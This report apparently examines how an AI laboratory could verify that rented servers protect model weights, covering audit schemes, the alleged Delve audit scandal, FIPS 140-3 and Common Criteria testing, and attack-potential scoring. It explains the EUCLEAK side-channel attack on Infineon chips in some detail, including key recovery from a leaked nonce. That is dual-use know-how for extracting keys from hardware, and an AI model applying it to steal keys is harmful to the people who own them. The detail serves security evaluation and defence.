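Accountants have their own safeguard, peer review, in which one firm examines another's work. Firms enrolled in the AICPA's programme must undergo a review every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In California, a firm that does accounting and auditing work cannot renew its licence without one, according to the Peer Review Oversight Committee's *2025 Annual Report*. The firm under review normally hires its own reviewer, so the reviewer can have a weaker form of the same conflict of interest.

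In 2026 the AICPA alerted its peer reviewers to the risk that an accounting firm gives different clients identical SOC 2 reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to the *Journal of Accountancy* article *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice-president, said that some firms were relying too heavily on software platforms that prepare a client for its audit. Under AICPA rules, an audit that ignores the client's particular risks is "nonconforming", which means that it fails to meet professional standards. But a reviewer who opens only one file may miss the copying, because detecting it requires comparing that file with another client's.

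The AICPA therefore told reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, to pick several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners in the firm and compare them with one another and with the previous year's. A firm that fails may have to revise its quality system or pay an outsider to review its completed work. Tim Kindem, the AICPA official who wrote the article, does not mention recalling reports that customers already rely on. The alert is good evidence that the problem exists, since the AICPA has reason to play it down, but it does not show how common the problem is.

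Publishing reports is another safeguard, but schemes differ in how much they make public. Anyone can read a product's security target, or the summary of how a FIPS module protects its keys. Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only under a confidentiality agreement, and an ISO certificate may run to only a page or two. Brundage and colleagues cite findings from financial auditing that quality may improve when companies disclose the terms on which they hired the auditor, and that results improve when the lead auditor signs personally.

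Brundage and colleagues also recommend limiting the share of an assessor's income that comes from one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of yearly fees, but that would be hard to meet with so few leading AI companies. They would prefer that someone else pay: an insurer, a regulator, or a fund supported by an industry-wide levy. Insurers lose money when an assessor misses a serious risk, so they have a reason to want accurate reports. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and did not recommend any one of them. Some insurers are already moving into the field. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have launched a joint certification for business risk from AI systems, which is a much broader subject than protecting model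 weights from insiders.

### Audited organisations that failed

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued digital certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine sites. An outside auditor had certified its policies and procedures against a European standard for such issuers. In the summer of 2011 an intruder issued at least 531 false certificates from its systems, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, reported that September that DigiNotar kept its certificate-issuing servers in a well-protected room, shielded even against eavesdropping on radio emissions. But staff could reach the servers over the office management network, and all of them accepted the same login, which had a weak password. DigiNotar went bankrupt that month. A physical inspection would have found little wrong with the room, so an AI laboratory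 should not accept a good one as evidence that the network leading into the room is secure.

In September 2013 Target, a US retailer, passed an assessment against the payment-card industry's security standard, which covers the systems that handle card data and whatever connects to them. Within about two months, thieves were collecting the details of some 40 million cards from its tills. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by US Senate Commerce Committee staff, reconstructs the attack, mostly from published accounts. The thieves had stolen a login that Target had given to a refrigeration contractor, and they apparently moved from there into more sensitive parts of the network. Target's weak point was a supplier with legitimate access, and the operator is in the same position in relation to the AI laboratory.

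Nobody disputed that the assessments in these two cases had taken place, but a 2026 dispute over the start-up Delve raised doubts about whether some assessors had done any independent work. Delve sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and similar certificates, and had claimed more than 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. An anonymous customer, writing as deepdelver in *Delve* (2026), alleged that the company drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and that the audit firms signed them with little or no checking.

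Deepdelver alleges, from experience as a customer, that Delve's software supplied minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, ten standard risks to adopt as the company's risk assessment, and three ready-made security incidents to satisfy a requirement for practice drills. Deepdelver also says customers could publish a page listing their security measures before they had done any work. Other allegations rest on audit reports leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' summary of the claim, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak were nearly identical.

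Delve denied the accusations. According to TechInformed, the company said that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports, that only independent licensed auditors write the final opinions, and that customers may use their own auditor. Four days later it offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. The accusations remain unproven, and the accuser is an anonymous, dissatisfied customer. Similar wording is weak evidence by itself, because accountants reuse standard text. Identical risks, sample sizes and results for companies that do different work would be much harder to explain innocently, and the AICPA has told its peer reviewers to look for these features.

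One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, whose software passes requests between applications and AI models. LiteLLM advertised both SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001. In March 2026 attackers put malware into its software through a compromised component from another supplier, and the malware harvested login details from the systems it reached, as Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*. Accountants examine whether a company has suitable controls and follows them. A company can do both and still install a compromised component, so the breach does not show that the audit was false. LiteLLM nevertheless decided to recertify through a different platform and look for independent auditors, as its chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta*. The company has since completed the new SOC 2 Type II report, according to its *Our Updated SOC 2 Type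 2 Report Is Available*.

### Laws and agreements that call for outside audits

The EU's rules come closest to requiring outside evaluation of AI developers' models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, although Brundage and colleagues note that this requirement depends on finding qualified assessors. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

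The Code's security commitments require signatories to protect unreleased weights against insiders and restrict physical access to the machines that hold them. However, the outside evaluations it requires concern the model's behaviour. Gomez and colleagues found that the Code lets a company choose who checks its broader management of severe risks, provided that the results reach its board. A signatory could therefore meet that requirement with its own internal auditors, without any outsider having to inspect the machines.

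Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the people who assess AI. As drafted that year, Senate Bill 813 would have the state recognise private bodies that could certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence in some injury lawsuits. The bill left the content of the standards to those bodies. Assembly Bill 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors. Neither draft would require developers to hire an auditor, and neither set a standard for insiders or physical access.

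In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on the development of advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. The promise of an auditor will mean little for the security of model weights until someone settles whether the auditor may enter the data centres and whether it must report to anyone outside the company.

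None of these measures gives the AI laboratory a right to inspect the operator. The rules and promises apply to companies that develop AI, but the operator only rents out machines. The laboratory will have to obtain that right by contract.

### Choosing for the rented servers

The laboratory can accept many of the operator's existing reports and authorisations as support for its claim about remote attackers. A recent SOC 2 Type II report covering the hosting service, or a FedRAMP authorisation if the operator serves US agencies, would give some evidence that staff install updates, control logins and watch the network. The laboratory would still want an assessor to attack the hypervisor and the program that answers customers.

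The laboratory should read the SOC 2 report with some suspicion. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, an article for companies that depend on such reports, suggests asking what the report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. It also advises being curious when dozens of organisations all report no incidents. For the rented servers, the laboratory would look up the data hall's address in the report's system description and check whether the operator carved out the landlord or a maintenance contractor.

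The claim about the dishonest technician needs two kinds of evidence, and no single scheme supplies both. One is a test of the processors and accelerators against someone with physical access, under a security target that does not assume a trusted administrator. The other is an examination of the hall and the maintenance procedures by an assessor who tries to get past them. The operator could commission this examination separately and have the assessor test the claim itself instead of working through a checklist.

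No scheme in the table can certify the claim about the state-backed team. Auditors would have to assume that one of the people they interviewed was lying. No assessor can yet offer AAL-4, which is built on roughly that assumption. The laboratory could ask an assessor to check the site against the controls RAND published for its third level, and describe the result as a review at RAND SL3. It should not present the review as evidence that the site could withstand a fourth-class attacker.

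The contract for a new assessment can reduce the conflict of interest. The laboratory could choose the assessor, or choose from a list that both sides accept, and split the fee with the operator. It should have the right to read the full report, including any tests the operator failed. The operator may reasonably object that a full report would expose weaknesses to a customer that shares the building with its own rivals. As a compromise, the laboratory's security staff could read the report at the operator's office without taking a copy.

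Assessors also need monitoring, because they may need keys, logins and diagrams of the building to test whether someone could steal the weights, which makes them insiders. Gomez and colleagues warn that giving auditors more technical information improves the audit but increases the security risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest lending assessors monitored devices, having them work on site, or dividing the job so that no one person sees everything. The AI laboratory can reduce the risk further by having the assessor try to steal a dummy file of the same size as the weights, so that a successful theft reveals the weakness without releasing the real weights.

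Finding a suitable assessor may take longer than writing the contract. Brundage and colleagues describe conventional security auditing as mature, with many firms to choose from, but say that assessing the protection of model weights is far less developed. An accounting firm may know how to sample key requests but have nobody who can probe an accelerator, while a hardware laboratory may be able to do that but have no experience of judging a maintenance rota. The AI laboratory may therefore have to hire both, and should make one of them responsible for the joint conclusion. Otherwise each could assume that the other had checked a shared control, such as the door between the corridor and the rack.

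## Testing hardware against an attacker who holds it

The hardware laboratory, one of two assessors that the AI laboratory may have to hire, has to find out what the technician could do with a component in their hands. Someone holding a device can open it, measure the signals it gives off, or run it at the wrong voltage until it makes a mistake they can exploit. Testing laboratories do most of this work under FIPS 140-3 or the Common Criteria. They check a device against a fixed list of protections for FIPS 140-3, while for the Common Criteria they try to break it and then work out how much effort the break took. The Common Criteria result therefore depends heavily on how they count effort.

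### From samples to certificate

Suppose a chip maker wants a Common Criteria certificate for a key-storage chip, the kind that holds the key for decrypting the AI laboratory's weights in the invented data centre. The maker sends the testing laboratory a security target, design documents, records of its own tests and a supply of chips.

Under the evaluation manual from Common Criteria (2022), evaluators first check that the maker has recorded its test plans, expected results and actual results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. If those results suggest that part of the chip may not work as specified, the evaluators should test that part themselves.

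The evaluators also check that the chips carry the same reference as the product named in the security target and that the settings match. They then consider which of the vendor's objectives for the environment apply to the test bench. For example, if the vendor requires a single network connection, they would test the device with one connection.

The attacks come next. For smart cards and similar chips, evaluators in the EU must at least consider the attacks described in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency. They agree with the certification body which ones to try. The main groups are:

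- Opening the chip. With chemicals and a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and adds material at microscopic scale, an attacker can read internal signals or cut the wire to a security sensor.
- Inducing faults. A dip in the supply voltage or a laser flash at the right moment can make the chip skip an instruction, such as the one that checks a password. An attacker can also compare correct and faulty encryption results and calculate the key from the differences.
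- Measuring side channels. Because a chip's power use varies with the data it processes, an attacker can record it with a resistor and a digital oscilloscope, and then work out the key statistically.

ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three person-months, and testing a product built on an already certified chip to take one to three. RAND's fourth class of attacker has 100 people for a year, about 400 times the labour ENISA expects for a new chip. Evaluators do have the maker's documents and cooperation, which a thief would lack. Evaluators who extract part of a key may also stop there and estimate how long the rest would take.

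The laboratory describes its attacks in a report and scores them. The maker can contest a score, and if the two cannot agree, the certification body decides. The certification body then grants or refuses the certificate.

FIPS 140-3 testing is more like an inspection. The laboratory works through requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 24759, as modified by NIST, the US government's standards institute. The requirements specify what the laboratory must test and what evidence the vendor must supply. NIST publishes the names of products that laboratories are testing, but its *IUT List* (2026) warns that the certification programme has no detailed information about them at this stage. When the laboratory submits its report, the product moves to another public list and waits for government reviewers.

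The wait for a reviewer can be much longer than the review. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, from a site that archives the official lists, gives the dates for a security component that Amazon Web Services uses on its Nitro Cards. The component waited 329 days for a reviewer, and the review took 25 days. The laboratory and the reviewers spent another 23 days resolving comments, and the component reached the final step on 5 June 2026. During the wait, the operator could truthfully have told customers that the component was "in process", although no reviewer had looked at it.

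### The physical levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 has four levels of physical security, each adding requirements to the one below. The table combines summaries by atsec (2019) and the chip maker AMD (*Physical Security*).

| Level | What the device must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components, meaning ordinary commercial parts |
| 2 | An opaque cover or enclosure, and tamper evidence such as a seal that breaks |
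| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating; tamper detection and response on covers and doors; protection against probes pushed through openings; individually numbered seals; and either built-in protection against extreme conditions or a pass in laboratory tests under them |
| 4 | Tamper detection and response around the whole enclosure; built-in protection against extreme conditions; protection against induced faults |

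At Level 1, the testing laboratory is not required to test any barrier that would stop a technician from opening the device. At Level 2, the technician can still get in, but will leave a broken seal or a scratched coating. That evidence helps the AI laboratory only if someone inspects the device before the thief does damage with the stolen key. Numbered seals, which FIPS 140-3 introduces at Level 3, stop a thief from replacing a broken seal with an identical new one if the operator has recorded their numbers.

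Tamper response begins at Level 3, where the device must immediately erase every key and password it holds in readable form when someone opens a cover or door. A thief who cuts through a side panel might avoid the door sensor but would still have to get through a strong enclosure. At Level 4, sensors surround the whole device.

The requirements for extreme conditions deal with an attacker who chills the device or raises its voltage until it misbehaves, without opening the case. A Level 3 vendor can either build in circuits that react when conditions leave the normal range or have the laboratory demonstrate that the device stays secure outside that range. A Level 4 vendor must build in the circuits.

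A device's overall FIPS 140-3 level can differ from its level for physical security. The standard has separate requirements for areas such as software, user authentication and physical security, and a product's overall level is the lowest it achieves in any of them. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of the laboratory's recent certificates, includes an Apple hardware module with an overall Level 2 and Level 3 for physical security. It also lists encryption software from Amazon and Oracle at Level 1. Software has no physical enclosure, so its certificate gives no assurance about the machine it runs on.

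Vendors must publish a security policy that gives the level for each area. For example, Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) has entries for physical security, environmental testing and non-invasive (side-channel) attacks. The AI laboratory should read the entry on non-invasive attacks with particular care, since a strong casing does not stop a chip from giving off radio signals.

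None of the levels measures how long a device would resist a skilled attacker. Even after a laboratory confirms that a device has a strong enclosure and a working erase circuit, someone may find a cheap way around both.

### How hard Common Criteria evaluators look

A Common Criteria certificate can include one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At AVA_VAN.1, the evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses in similar products and test whether this product has them. From AVA_VAN.2 they also study the vendor's design documents, and from AVA_VAN.3 they can see source code or circuit designs. The search becomes more methodical at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, and the evaluators must consider more capable attackers. iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for tamper-resistant chips, uses the top two levels.

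A low level also limits what evaluators have to report. FMV, the Swedish agency that runs the country's certification body, tells evaluators that they will usually not have thought of attacks that need much more skill than the chosen level. At AVA_VAN.2, they need to report only the remaining weaknesses that a slightly stronger attacker could use. If a product is certified at that level, the absence of reported attacks by a well-equipped criminal is not a sign that none exist.

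### The attack-potential score

Attack potential is a points total for the effort that an attack takes. Evaluators score the successful attack that requires the least effort, since it determines how secure the product is, and compare the total with a threshold. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made ENISA's current point table mandatory for new EU certifications of smart cards and similar chips.

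ENISA has evaluators score two stages of the attack separately. The first, identification, covers all the work up to a first successful demonstration and ends with a script that someone else could follow. In the second, exploitation, a different attacker uses the script on another copy of the chip. ENISA assumes that the first attacker shares everything, but concedes that rival criminal gangs might not. The general Common Criteria method combines the two stages and uses different point values, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, so totals from the two methods cannot be compared.

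| Factor | Grade | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months, if measurements justify the estimate | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient: can follow an existing procedure | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert: can devise or adapt an attack, or run very complex tools | 5 | 4 |
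| | Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted: shared under a confidentiality agreement | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive: known to particular teams at the maker | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical: need-to-know, on secured premises | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+: known to a few individuals | 9 | Counts as High |
| Chips needed | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
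| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard: up to €10,000 | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised: €10,000 to €200,000 | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke: over €200,000 | 5 | 6 |
| | Several bespoke machines | 7 | 8 |
| Special test samples | Public, or not needed | 0 | Not allowed |
| | Restricted | 2 | Not allowed |
| | Sensitive | 5 | Not allowed |
| | Critical | 9 | Not allowed |

The evaluators add the points for both stages. A product can earn a given AVA_VAN level only if the lowest-scoring successful attack reaches the total required for that level.

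| Total points | The chip resists attackers whose potential is | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | No level |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

A chip also gets a High rating, whatever its other points, if any factor is "not practical". ENISA uses a formula to set this threshold for the number of chips an attack needs. If the maker will build *n* chips, finding an attack stops being practical at 2,000 chips or *n* / (1 + (log *n*)²), whichever is lower. Repeating the attack stops being practical at 500 chips or *n* / (1 + (log *n*)³), whichever is lower. For a chip with 20,000 copies, the limits are 1,025 and 248. The limits fall quickly for rare products because a thief would struggle to collect so many chips.

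### One score worked in full

In a hypothetical attack on the key-storage chip, an expert uses a €250,000 ion-beam machine. The expert removes the chip's cover, cuts the wire to a sensor, and connects to an internal line that carries the key. Learning where to cut takes six weeks and ruins about a dozen chips. The expert also needs documents that the maker gives customers under a confidentiality agreement. Afterwards, another expert with the script can repeat the attack on a single chip in four days.

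| Factor | Finding | Points | Repeating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six weeks | 5 | Four days | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Expert | 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Restricted documents | 2 | Only the script | 0 |
| Chips needed | About a dozen | 1 | One | 0 |
| Equipment | Bespoke | 5 | Bespoke | 6 |
| Special test samples | None | 0 | Not allowed | – |
| Total | | 18 | | 14 |

The total is 32, so the chip can receive an AVA_VAN.5 certificate if nobody finds an easier attack. The evaluators broke the chip but can still pass it because the attack was difficult enough.

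Suppose the price of the ion-beam machine falls to €150,000. ENISA grades equipment mainly by its purchase price, new or refurbished, so the machine's grade drops to specialised. The attack's score falls by two points in each stage, to a total of 28. The chip is then rated as resisting only attackers of Moderate potential and no longer qualifies for AVA_VAN.5.

Publishing the attack method also lowers the score. If the machine still costs €250,000 but a researcher publishes where to cut, the next expert might develop the attack in under a week. Finding the attack then earns two points for time instead of five, and the total is 29. The expertise points stay the same, because ENISA counts someone who can carry out a newly published attack as an expert, and ion-beam machines need an expert operator even for routine work. If the machine also becomes cheaper, the total is 25, the lowest score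 that counts as Moderate.

The score can also drop if the maker distributes its test samples too freely. Evaluators may ask for special samples, such as chips that run any test program they like or chips whose key they already know. Suppose these let the evaluators develop the original attack in under a week and ruin fewer than ten chips, which removes four points from the original score of 32. They must then add points for how hard the samples would be for a thief to get, and use the lower of the totals with and without the samples. If only a few named teams can get the samples, the new total is 33, so the original 32 stands. If the maker sends them to any customer who signs a confidentiality agreement, the new total is 30, and the chip fails at AVA_VAN.5.

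If every copy of the chip held the same key, an attacker who extracted it from one chip would have the key for all of them, so ENISA would give no points for repeating the attack. The total would be 18, which is Basic.

### What the total can hide

The score is less precise than it looks because it depends on judgements about expertise, secrecy and time, and a difference of one point can decide whether a chip gets a certificate. The vendor can dispute each judgement, and the main check is the certification body's final decision.

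Adding the two stages together is a bigger problem for the AI laboratory. To find an attack, a sophisticated team might need several kinds of expert, critical design documents, more than a month, 90 chips and several bespoke machines, which earns 27 points. If a proficient person could then repeat the attack in under an hour with equipment costing less than €10,000, the second stage would add only four. The total of 31 would give the chip a High rating, even though the operator's technician could break it during a maintenance visit with a supplied script. RAND's fourth-class attackers could develop the attack and recruit the technician to carry it out. The AI laboratory should therefore ask the vendor for the points in each stage as well as the total.

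Attackers other than states could also defeat a product rated High. The 32-point attack takes an expert, six weeks and a €250,000 machine, all within the means of a crime syndicate in RAND's third class.

Some features of the data centre would make the attack harder than its score indicates. An attacker can practise on, and ruin, a dozen chips bought on the open market, but the key to the weights may be in only one chip, which an unreliable method could destroy. The score doesn't reflect this, because any attack that needs fewer than ten chips gets zero points for the number of chips required.

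A slow attack would be more harmful when the hardware holds the key to the weights. If the thief already has a copy of the encrypted file, cancelling the key at the data centre will not stop them from decrypting it, so the attack is worth doing for as long as the weights have value. In one of ENISA's examples, by contrast, a card holds keys that its issuer cancels within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is not practical.

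Operators usually store keys in a complete device with its own case, not a bare chip. ENISA has a separate method for scoring these "security boxes". One factor in ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices* is the window of opportunity, meaning the access an attacker needs to carry out the attack. The smart-card method assumes that the attacker has obtained samples and can study them without a time limit. The method for security boxes is a better fit for a technician who has to finish before the shift ends.

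### Which parts of an AI server have certificates

A certificate applies to a named product and often to specific hardware and firmware versions, both of which NIST (2025) lists for many products. A buyer has to match the operator's equipment to the entry, because a related model from the same vendor may have no certificate. NIST also notes that the certification mark does not mean government endorsement of the product.

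Nvidia's H100 accelerator has FIPS 140-3 certificate 5446 at an overall Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that worked with Nvidia on the certification. Corsec gives only the overall level and refers readers to the security policy for details. Because the overall level is the lowest of the module's individual ratings, the module should reach at least Level 2 for physical security, which requires evidence of tampering but no response to it. Even a higher level would provide little assurance about the model's weights, since FIPS 140-3 protects a module's keys and related secrets and has no requirement for a model stored in an accelerator's memory.

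The certificate also arrived late in the product's life. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists the H100 as in testing from 22 February 2024. NIST numbers certificates in order and issued number 5051 on 5 August 2025, so the H100's certificate, number 5446, came at least 17 months after testing began. Nvidia has since released newer accelerators, which that certificate does not cover. According to sec-certs, a security module in Vera, Nvidia's newer host processor, entered government review only on 16 September 2026 and had no certificate during that review.

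Key-storage modules are further ahead. Security Solutions Media's *Entrust achieves certification FIPS 140-3 from US government* reports a Level 3 certificate for Entrust's nShield 5 series. As with the H100, the physical security level must be at least as high as the overall level, so these modules should erase their keys when someone opens them.

Network encryptors protect data traveling between buildings. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft calls for encryptors that meet at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3, with two from different suppliers in series so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. However, the CN Series, a well-known family of encryptors from Senetas and Thales, was still in testing on 30 November 2025, according to sec-certs.

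Common Criteria certificates are most useful for the smallest hardware parts. Many servers have a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and helps check the software that starts the machine. TPMs are in the same EU category as smart cards, so evaluators physically attack them when testing at the upper levels. Infineon's TPMs and other security chips passed about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or higher, but the evaluators all missed a flaw that Roche exploited with a few minutes of physical access in *EUCLEAK* (2024).

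The European Commission's list of recommended protection profiles includes TPMs and key-storage modules, but none for AI accelerators or server processors. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to have tamper protection around their computing cores and memory, where data is unencrypted during computation. Without a recommended profile, a vendor could still write its own security target. If the target left out physical attacks, as commercial threat models do, the accelerator could be certified without anyone opening it.

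| Component | Example | Certificate | Physical security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Nvidia H100 | FIPS 140-3, overall Level 2 | Should be at least Level 2: tamper evidence |
| Host processor's security module | Nvidia Vera | None yet; in government review since September 2026 | Not yet certified |
| Server security component | AWS Nitro Card | FIPS 140-3; final step in June 2026 | Check the security policy |
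| Programmable chip | AMD Versal | None yet; in testing in 2026 | Not yet certified |
| Key-storage module | Entrust nShield 5 | FIPS 140-3, overall Level 3 | Should be at least Level 3: tamper response |
| Network encryptor | Senetas and Thales CN Series | In testing in November 2025 | Not certified at that date |
| Trusted platform module | Infineon | Common Criteria, AVA_VAN.4 or higher | Evaluators attack the chip |
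| Encryption software | Amazon AWS-LC, Oracle Linux OpenSSL | FIPS 140-3, Level 1 | None |

For the rented servers, the AI laboratory can ask the operator to keep the decryption key in a module with physical security at Level 3 or above, which would make the key hard for the technician to steal from storage. But the servers have to decrypt the weights to use them, and the accelerator that does this is certified for tamper evidence at best. The technician could also tap the wires between a processor and its memory, which none of the certificates in the table covers. A hardware laboratory could test an assembled server against an attacker with the technician's tools and time limit, but the AI laboratory would have to commission that test itself and write the pass mark into the contract.

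## How certified products were later broken

Researchers have extracted keys from chips with a Common Criteria certificate at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level, so an operator can't rule out the theft of an AI laboratory's decryption key by storing it in such a chip. Criminals have also tapped a payment terminal whose sellers advertised a Common Criteria evaluation. Murdoch and colleagues asked whether the evaluation or the scheme had failed in such cases. The difference matters to a buyer because a more careful evaluation laboratory might have found a flaw in a part it examined, but not one outside the certified boundary.

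### EUCLEAK, a leak that evaluators overlooked

Infineon is one of the biggest makers of secure elements, the small chips that hold keys in bank cards, passports, login devices and TPMs. A secure element should use its keys without revealing them, even to someone holding the chip. EUCLEAK, an attack that Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab published in September 2024, exploits faulty code in Infineon's chips to copy out a signing key. He estimated that the code had been there for more than 14 years.

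The chips sign messages with a standard method called ECDSA. Each chip holds a private key, d, and anyone with the matching public key can check its signatures. For every signature the chip picks a new secret random number, k, derives a public number r from it, and computes a second public number, s:

s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod N

Here h is a fingerprint of the message, N is a fixed public number, and "mod N" means that only the remainder after dividing by N counts. The term k⁻¹ is the inverse of k, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k. An attacker who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation, because everything in it except d is then known:

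d = r⁻¹ × (k × s − h) mod N

The chip therefore has to protect k as carefully as the private key itself.

Infineon's code computed the inverse of k with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides one number by another, then divides the smaller number by the remainder, and repeats this until the remainder is zero. In Infineon's version, the time each division took depended on the numbers involved. A probe held above the chip can record its electromagnetic field, and the recording shows how long each division took. Roche used those times to work out which number the chip was inverting.

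Infineon had expected some leakage, so the chip multiplied k by a random number, called a mask, before inverting it and removed the mask afterwards. An attacker could therefore recover only the masked value from the recording. But the mask was 32 bits long, so a computer could try all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible values. Each guess gives a candidate for k, and so for d, that the attacker can check against the public key. Infineon fixed this by making the mask as long as k, which was 256 bits in the signatures Roche tested, leaving too many possible values to search.

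### What the attack takes

The attacker needs the device long enough to open it and record for a few minutes. Roche tried two ways of opening a YubiKey 5C, a USB device that people use to log in to websites. Cutting along the edge of the case took a few minutes, and digging a hole above the chip took seconds. He did not have to open the chip's own package. A thief who wanted to return the key unnoticed would have to repair the case, which Roche did not study.

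The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer, and a version of it fits in a backpack. For the YubiKey measurements Roche used a better oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but he was confident the cheaper one would have been enough. The computation, done after the device was back with its owner, took about 24 hours, and he expected more engineering work to cut it to less than an hour. An attacker has to repeat the recording and the computation for every key on the chip.

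Finding the attack was much harder than repeating it. The project ran over two years, with long pauses. Roche began with a cheap smart card, the Feitian A22, which contains a similar Infineon chip and accepts keys the user already knows, so he could compare each recording with the right answer. An attack like EUCLEAK can therefore get a high Common Criteria points total because it was hard to discover, even though a second attacker would need little to repeat it.

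Roche carried out the full attack on the Feitian card and on a YubiKey 5Ci. On a newer Infineon chip, the Optiga Trust M, he confirmed the same timing differences but did not extract a key. On Infineon's Optiga TPM, he saw a pattern that looked like the same calculation. He concluded that every Infineon security chip running Infineon's own cryptographic library was vulnerable, which Infineon neither confirmed nor denied. The later fixes, which included new firmware for the TPMs, support his conclusion.

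A server's TPM can sign reports about the software that started the machine, so someone who copied its signing key could produce false reports from a different computer. An AI laboratory would be vulnerable to this attack if it relied on those reports, the TPM signed them with ECDSA, and the operator's technician had a few undisturbed minutes with the open server.

*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how his team at the security company NCC Group reproduced part of EUCLEAK in late 2024. The team had two weeks and no time to order commercial probes, so they made one by bending the core of a thin cable into a loop half a millimetre wide. The login device signs only when someone touches it, so they soldered on a relay to imitate a finger. They also chained three amplifiers to make the signal strong enough.

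They captured the signature and could make out the features that leak the key, but the two weeks ran out before they had a recording clean enough to extract the key or had done the processing. Their work confirms that people without NinjaLab's probe can obtain the signal, but of the two, only Roche has recovered a key. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, acknowledged to Roche in April 2024 that the attack affected its whole YubiKey 5 series.

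### How 80 evaluations missed it

Evaluators at these levels may read the source code, whereas Roche had to infer Infineon's algorithm from months of measurements. Roche (2025) told a conference of cryptographers that an evaluation with such access should catch flaws of this type. He offered time limits and cognitive biases as explanations for why the evaluators had missed this one.

Limited evaluation time may partly explain why certified products were later broken. The three person-months ENISA gives for a new chip have to cover every attack on ENISA's list, and Roche spent longer than that on one calculation. But his work included reverse engineering, which evaluators can mostly skip.

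Roche did not say what he meant by bias, but his paper contains a likely example. According to Roche, researchers wrote in 2020 that LibreSSL, a widely used encryption program, relied on the extended Euclidean algorithm for protection against side channels. They considered the algorithm safe there because nobody had published an attack. An evaluator who shared that view, and who saw that Infineon had also added a mask, would have had little reason to spend scarce days measuring the inversion.

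Many of the 80 evaluations concerned the same few chip families, with the same flawed calculation in the library, so the number is less impressive than it sounds. If later evaluators relied on earlier findings, or chose their tests from the same list of expected attacks, their evaluations added little chance of finding the flaw.

### What became of the certificates

Roche told Infineon and the German and French certification bodies about the flaw on 19 April 2024. Infineon reported a working patch on 26 July, and Roche published his findings in September. The table gives his count of the certificates for each chip family up to then, and the library versions that contain the fix, which he listed in a 2025 talk. A maintenance report extends a certificate to a slightly changed product.

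| Chip family | Certifications | Maintenance reports | Fixed library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 90 nm | 41 | 19 | None |
| 16-bit, 65 nm | 19 | 7 | 2.09.002 |
| Arm SC300 | 16 | 1 | 3.05.002 and 3.35.001 |
| Armv8-M, 28 nm | 1 | 0 | 4.08.001 |
| Total | 77 | 27 | |

The oldest family, with more than half of the certificates, has no fixed library. It includes several TPMs first certified between 2014 and 2018, which older servers may still contain. In most products nobody can replace the library once the chip is in use, so the flaw will last as long as the device. Yubico, for example, switched to its own library in May 2024, but YubiKeys sold with earlier firmware cannot receive it.

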